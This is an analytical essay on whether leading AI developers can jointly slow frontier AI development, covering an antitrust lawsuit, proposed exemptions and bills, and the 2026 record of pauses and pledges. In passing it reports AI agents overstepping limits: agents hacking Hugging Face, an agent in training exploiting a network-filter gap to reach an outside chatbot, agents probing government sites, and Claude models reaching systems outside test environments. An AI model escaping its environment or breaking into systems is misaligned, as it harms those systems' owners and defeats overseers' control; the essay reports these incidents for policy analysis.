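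*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They object to the private deal they say the companies made instead.

None of the allegations has been proved yet. By 3 October the companies had received the complaint but not answered it. Their responses were due in mid-October, and a first case conference was scheduled for 23 December. No judge had yet certified a class, which would let the four plaintiffs represent other subscribers. Private citizens took less than a week to file the case, which no federal agency had done.

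### Would an exemption protect the public or the companies?

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his September essay, which asked the government to arrange safety talks among the companies, or at least to enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

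Both can be right, because safety work and pacing carry different antitrust risks. Felstead thought that joint testing and sharing accident reports would probably survive a legal challenge. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Developers could do all of this without agreeing on how fast to advance. A joint limit on speed is much harder to defend under current law.

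One argument against an exemption is that companies can profit from slowing down together. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on research, mostly to avoid falling behind the other. If both halve their spending, neither falls behind and each saves $5 billion, but their customers wait longer for better models. The companies would gain from this even if AI were safe, so their willingness to slow down together doesn't show that AI is dangerous enough to justify a slowdown.

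How much developers would gain from a joint slowdown depends on where their profits come from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a joint slowdown reduces profit growth in proportion to α − β, the gain from a firm's own progress minus the loss from its rival's. This difference is large if developers mainly attract new customers and small if they mainly take customers from each other, in which case a joint slowdown is closer to an ordinary cartel.

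Critics also accuse the leaders of trying to keep newcomers out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares letting leading AI companies write safety rules to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. Karpf argued that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic has already adopted, so the rules would cost its rivals more. Karpf still thought Amodei's concern about AI was genuine. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Amodei called it an oversimplification to treat all regulation as protection for big companies, and said the effect depended on the regulation's contents.

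Suspicion of the companies' motives crosses party lines in Washington. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. By October the Trump administration was calling their request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critical of both the companies and the administration, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

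These objections are strong against a broad exemption, which would let companies decide for themselves what safety requires, but weaker against permission for a specific limit that outsiders test and that expires unless renewed. Free entry would also help, because the leaders can't easily use a pause to protect their profits if newcomers can still catch up and offer customers an alternative. But newcomers are also one of the main threats to a pause, so free entry makes the leaders' motives credible while making their restraint harder to sustain.

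### What each remedy would permit

The quickest remedy is guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. The agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, over the dissent of Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner. On 23 February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, which they were still working on in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

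The old guidelines included "safety zones" in which the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful. One covered companies whose combined market share was at most 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Neither would cover a collaboration among most of the frontier developers, because together they would hold too much of the market and leave too few comparable rivals outside.

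Several organisations asked the agencies for broader protection. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, proposed a safe harbour for research collaborations with up to 25% of the market, which would still exclude a collaboration among most of the leading developers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wanted a safe harbour specifically for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, supported safe harbours for testing models and sharing information about misuse in *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026), but said that exchanges of future output and innovation plans should remain "highly suspect". A pacing agreement would probably require such exchanges, because developers would have to know what training runs their rivals planned.

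In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI down need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case and said antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against lost competition. This expert still preferred guidance to a statute, because an agency can withdraw outdated guidance.

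Guidance would reassure companies that want to run joint tests, but it wouldn't settle whether they may agree to pause. It doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration could change it. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states how it would respond to a particular plan. A favorable letter would give a carefully designed pause some official support, but subscribers could still sue.

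Congress could offer firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses for companies that notify the government. In the example above, ending triple damages would lower the threshold for restraint from 0.8 to 0.6. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposed amending it to allow pauses that have a specific safety trigger, a time limit and a review process.

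Another model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. In June 2026, Representative Latta drafted an amendment that would have given AI companies a similar defence (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A company using it would have had to prove that it acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose. The amendment ruled out price fixing, market division and boycotts.

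Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks went further in a bill they introduced on 23 July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would let companies share information and also coordinate limited delays in response to defined security risks (PolicyRisk, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*). Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and a court could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased the risks. Google endorsed the bill in a statement released by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill.

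| Remedy | What it would permit | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Joint testing and sharing of safety findings | Private and state lawsuits, especially over a pause |
| Business review letter | One plan described in advance | The same lawsuits |
| Waiver for safety talks | Certain conversations | Whether companies may act on what they discuss |
| Wider research safe harbour | Joint research, and pauses if Congress adds them | Which pauses qualify |
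| Schiff–Banks bill | Sharing information and limited joint delays | How long a delay may last before a court stops it |
| Mandatory limits | Any pause the law requires | Little under antitrust law |

Of these, the Schiff–Banks bill comes closest to what a voluntary pause would need. But it would cover only delays in response to a defined security risk, while pacing would slow development before anyone had found a particular danger. Companies that wanted to pace all frontier development might still need a broader law.

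The most secure solution is a statute that orders developers to stop when their models reach a stated level of capability. A company that obeys such a law isn't conspiring with anyone. The law would also bind newcomers, and it could provide the outside enforcement that nuclear operators had and AI developers lack. Felstead called action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term, and President Trump rejected calls for regulation in September. Under such a law, developers' restraint would no longer depend on what they expect of one another, though they could still use their influence to ask for the law.

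## What have the leading developers done so far?

No American law orders developers to slow their research, so their record shows how much they restrain themselves without one. The theory requires one developer to give something up and its rivals to notice and respond.

A gesture is better evidence of sincerity if it requires some sacrifice, because anyone can make a promise that requires none. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival sincerely wants restraint. If a sincere rival would certainly sign a harmless declaration and an insincere one would sign it 90% of the time, a signature raises the estimate only to 53%. Halting a training run is more informative. If a sincere rival would do it 60% of the time and an insincere one 20%, a halt raises the estimate to 75%.

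### Restraint without waiting for rivals

The government imposed some of the delays of 2026, so those delays were not restraint by the developers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable.

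OpenAI's training pauses are better evidence. The first came after OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the more advanced of the two models involved, a research prototype it had never planned to sell.

In August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its safety framework. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused some work and slowed the model's development. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the safeguards that would guide its pace, including more secure research environments and closer monitoring of models' written reasoning.

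OpenAI paused frontier model training again on 25 September, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again") in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Five days earlier, an agent in training had exploited a gap in the network filters around its test environment to reach a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run. It also suspended training, testing and tool use for its newest models, while ChatGPT and its service for software developers kept running.

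This was the second pause in three months. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

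OpenAI has twice stopped alone, although a developer never gains by doing so in the standard payoff table. An accident may change the payoffs, because a company that carries on with a faulty test environment risks lawsuits, new regulation and a worse accident. The pauses may also have been too short to hurt OpenAI's competitive position much. OpenAI later said the September pause did real competitive harm, but outsiders would find that hard to check because its products kept running as usual.

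According to 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three accidents of its own in which Claude models reached real systems outside the test environment. It then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Reassigning product engineers is a sacrifice for a company competing for customers, though Anthropic decides which training counts as non-essential.

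Anthropic's other unilateral steps were not direct responses to an accident at the company. In September it committed to hosting embedded evaluators, which takes some staff time and reduces its secrecy but slows it down little. In November Amodei described further voluntary steps and said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones is the most specific of these measures, and an embedded evaluator could easily check it.

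### Conditional offers

OpenAI made the oldest conditional pledge in its 2018 charter, where it promised to assist a rival that is close to artificial general intelligence instead of competing with it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The pledge seems to be written for a case where one project is clearly ahead. The charter doesn't specify which company should help the other if OpenAI and Anthropic are both that close.

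In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, which is closer to what the theory of repeated games requires. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Anthropic gave up nothing at the time by making the offer, because nobody could reliably verify a slowdown. Anthropic also did not specify how many rivals would have to slow down, by how much or for how long.

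In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from late July 2026, AI employees asked the American government to support work on ways to pace AI development across the whole frontier. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that, judging by his conversations with many of them, they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, rather than a pause. Signing therefore required little of them and bound no company.

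The statement may still have been useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means that each developer knows the others see the problem, and knows that the others know it sees the problem too. Developers that expect each other to race need something like this before they can begin to coordinate. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

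*OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 9 September that Pachocki thought developers might need to slow down as AI took over more research and monitoring became less reliable. Three days later, Amodei published the essay in which he publicly committed Anthropic to pacing.

Amodei wrote in an essay that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but that this did not mean halting training. He described three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, embedded evaluators. The second, coordination among companies in democracies, would include limits on the rate of unchecked progress and depend partly on government support.

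Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes the essay's caveat that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead.

The replies came within nine hours:

| Time on 12 September (US Eastern) | Who | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei, Anthropic | Published the essay |
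| About 11 a.m. | Musk, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman, OpenAI | Agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work |

Musk's reply was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. None of these replies included a date, an amount or a way of checking. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that otherwise people would know the proposal was a bid to capture regulators or an election-season stunt.

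OpenAI's next statements were slightly more definite. In October, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* endorsed pacing through collective action among developers, combined with government incentives and monitoring, and promised concrete proposals soon. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president.

Altman and Brockman built on Pachocki's proposal from the week before. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not propose a level for the first limit, name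 anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for breaking it.

They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. This promise doesn't depend on rivals, but it would be hard to enforce because observers may not be able to tell that a company is about to lose control until it has. Observers could check a numerical limit sooner, but OpenAI argued for shared limits on the grounds that cautious developers should not be left behind. Under the proposal, OpenAI would therefore give up little until its rivals agree.

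### Joint commitments

After developers ignored the 2023 letter's call for a pause, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum that July. It gave them a place to share safety research and agree on good practice, but did not limit how fast any member could advance.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, jointly promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, so one company could stop at a level of risk that another considered acceptable.

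Some developers were working together more closely by September 2026. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as of 15 September, OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They must therefore have started before Amodei's essay.

The year's main joint document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so it profits when they race.

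The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
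- An independent committee of the company's board oversees this work and receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Signing it also required little of the companies. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) noted that they already followed several of its recommendations and that existing safeguards had not always worked. Gan's expectation that the accord would not slow the race therefore seems reasonable.

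The promise to meet regularly and set common standards may be the accord's most useful feature for later cooperation, because it gives the companies a place to settle the kind of disputes that broke up many cartels. Outside audits of a company's controls could also give rivals some assurance that the controls work, though they would not reveal how fast the company was advancing. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

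### Departures from commitments

Developers have rarely broken a clear promise to slow down, mainly because they have made few. They have more often written exceptions into their promises or replaced them with weaker ones.

OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 lets the company reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year recommends some of its measures to the whole industry, because they would achieve much less if only one company adopted them.

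Such clauses protect a careful company from being the only one disadvantaged by restraint. They resemble the retaliation in tit for tat, but they are a weak threat, since a careless developer loses little when its rival becomes less careful. If several companies' frameworks contain the same exception, one reckless newcomer could release all of those companies from their stricter requirements.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise that if its safeguards were not ready, it would hold back training whatever its rivals did. Its revised policy separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. This change is the clearest departure from an earlier commitment in the record, and it fits the prisoner's dilemma, since Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have to stop alone. The June offer followed the same reasoning by making a slowdown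 depend on what other developers did.

OpenAI faced a similar test of its pledge to pause development at the "critical" level until it had better controls. After the Hugging Face incident, several outside experts told Fortune that a model might already have reached that level. OpenAI did not confirm it. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the critical threshold, and described the stronger safeguards it was preparing for release.

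That announcement came 25 days after OpenAI's first warning about Astra. Releasing the model didn't necessarily break the pledge, which allowed OpenAI to continue once it had better controls. But OpenAI itself decided when the controls were good enough. The September escape shows that a company can be too optimistic about its own precautions, though it happened in a research environment and doesn't show that the safeguards on the released model failed.

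Major releases continued through the autumn, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On the day Brockman signed the White House accord, OpenAI introduced a set of more capable and independent AI products, including a personal assistant. Basu cited a New York Times report, published during Altman's presentation, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

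None of these releases broke a promise, because neither the September statements nor the accord limited what a company could release. They are also imperfect evidence of racing, since a model released in October may have finished most of its training before the essay appeared, and a slowdown in September might not have reduced a developer's releases until 2027. But releases let a company profit from past racing and pay for future training, so they are not evidence that restraint had yet required much sacrifice.

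### Does any of this look like reciprocity?

The table compares the main steps of 2026 by cost, conditions and how easily outsiders could check them.

| Step | Cost to the developer | Conditions | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Real, but of unknown size | Ended when OpenAI was satisfied with its safeguards | With difficulty |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Modest | None | Yes |
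| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Small | None | Yes, through evaluators |
| Anthropic's June offer | None until rivals act | Rivals slow down verifiably | Too vague to check |
| July employee statement | Very small | Seeks government support first | Contains no promise |
| Replies to Amodei's essay | Very small | None stated | Too vague to check |
| White House accord | Small | None | Partly, through auditors |
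| OpenAI's November proposal | None until others agree | Developers share the limits | Once they set a limit |

The developers mostly made sacrifices regardless of what rivals did, and their conditional offers had not yet required any sacrifice. Reciprocity would mean that a developer made a real sacrifice because a rival had made one, and would otherwise have carried on as before.

The same-day replies to Amodei only superficially resemble reciprocity. Three executives responded to his statement only with statements of their own, and Altman's company, OpenAI, was already working with Anthropic on safety. OpenAI's September pause came 13 days after Altman endorsed pacing, but the company attributed it to an agent's escape five days before the pause. OpenAI also said it would restart when its safeguards were ready, regardless of what Anthropic or Google did.

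Anthropic could keep training during that pause without breaking its June offer, which referred to several developers and required verification. The pause could otherwise have tested the offer, since a leading rival had stopped training its best models. A more specific offer, such as "if OpenAI halts training for a month, so will we," would have put more pressure on both companies, but an antitrust lawyer would also have been more likely to see it as an agreement.

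Two exchanges are better candidates for reciprocal cooperation. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators on 12 September, and 17 days later its main American rivals endorsed independent outside evaluation. In November OpenAI published a record of its models' perplexity, and Anthropic answered within two weeks by publishing its own figures. In the second exchange, both companies disclosed information that could help their competitors. This cooperation was small and slowed neither company down, but it may be how rivals learn to trust each other with larger concessions.

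The record contains even less evidence of the threat of retaliation that is supposed to sustain restraint. No developer publicly abandoned a limit in 2026 to punish a particular rival for racing. They may have had no reason to, because none of them had accepted a joint limit on speed that a rival could break.

Other explanations fit much of the record at least as well. Public pressure was intense in September. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee resigned days before Amodei's essay and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives". The midterm elections were less than two months away, and Berkowitz reported that legislators had begun to see political advantage in cracking down on AI. OpenAI announced its September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government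 websites.

The industry also had reason to fear the government. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. Fear of government action explains the timing of the September statements and the accord quite well. It explains OpenAI's November proposal less well, because by then Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and had left the companies to police themselves. Congress could still act, however.

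Commercial interest is harder to test because it can explain almost any position. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for a slower pace, and it might have wanted to preserve its lead. But OpenAI and xAI, which had reason to think they were behind, endorsed the same idea, perhaps hoping that a slower Anthropic would be easier to catch. Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares, saying it could make safety decisions better as a private company. The delay seems costly, but Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

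Companies may also imitate one another to attract staff. Amodei described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice had persuaded them to choose Anthropic. Those companies usually became more interested in the practice after a few recruits had told them. So a developer can copy a rival's safety practices without fearing that the rival will race. Competition for staff could spread practices that employees value, such as outside evaluation. It could also spread a slower pace if enough researchers preferred to work for a company that paced itself. More than a thousand researchers had already signed a statement asking for the means to pace development.
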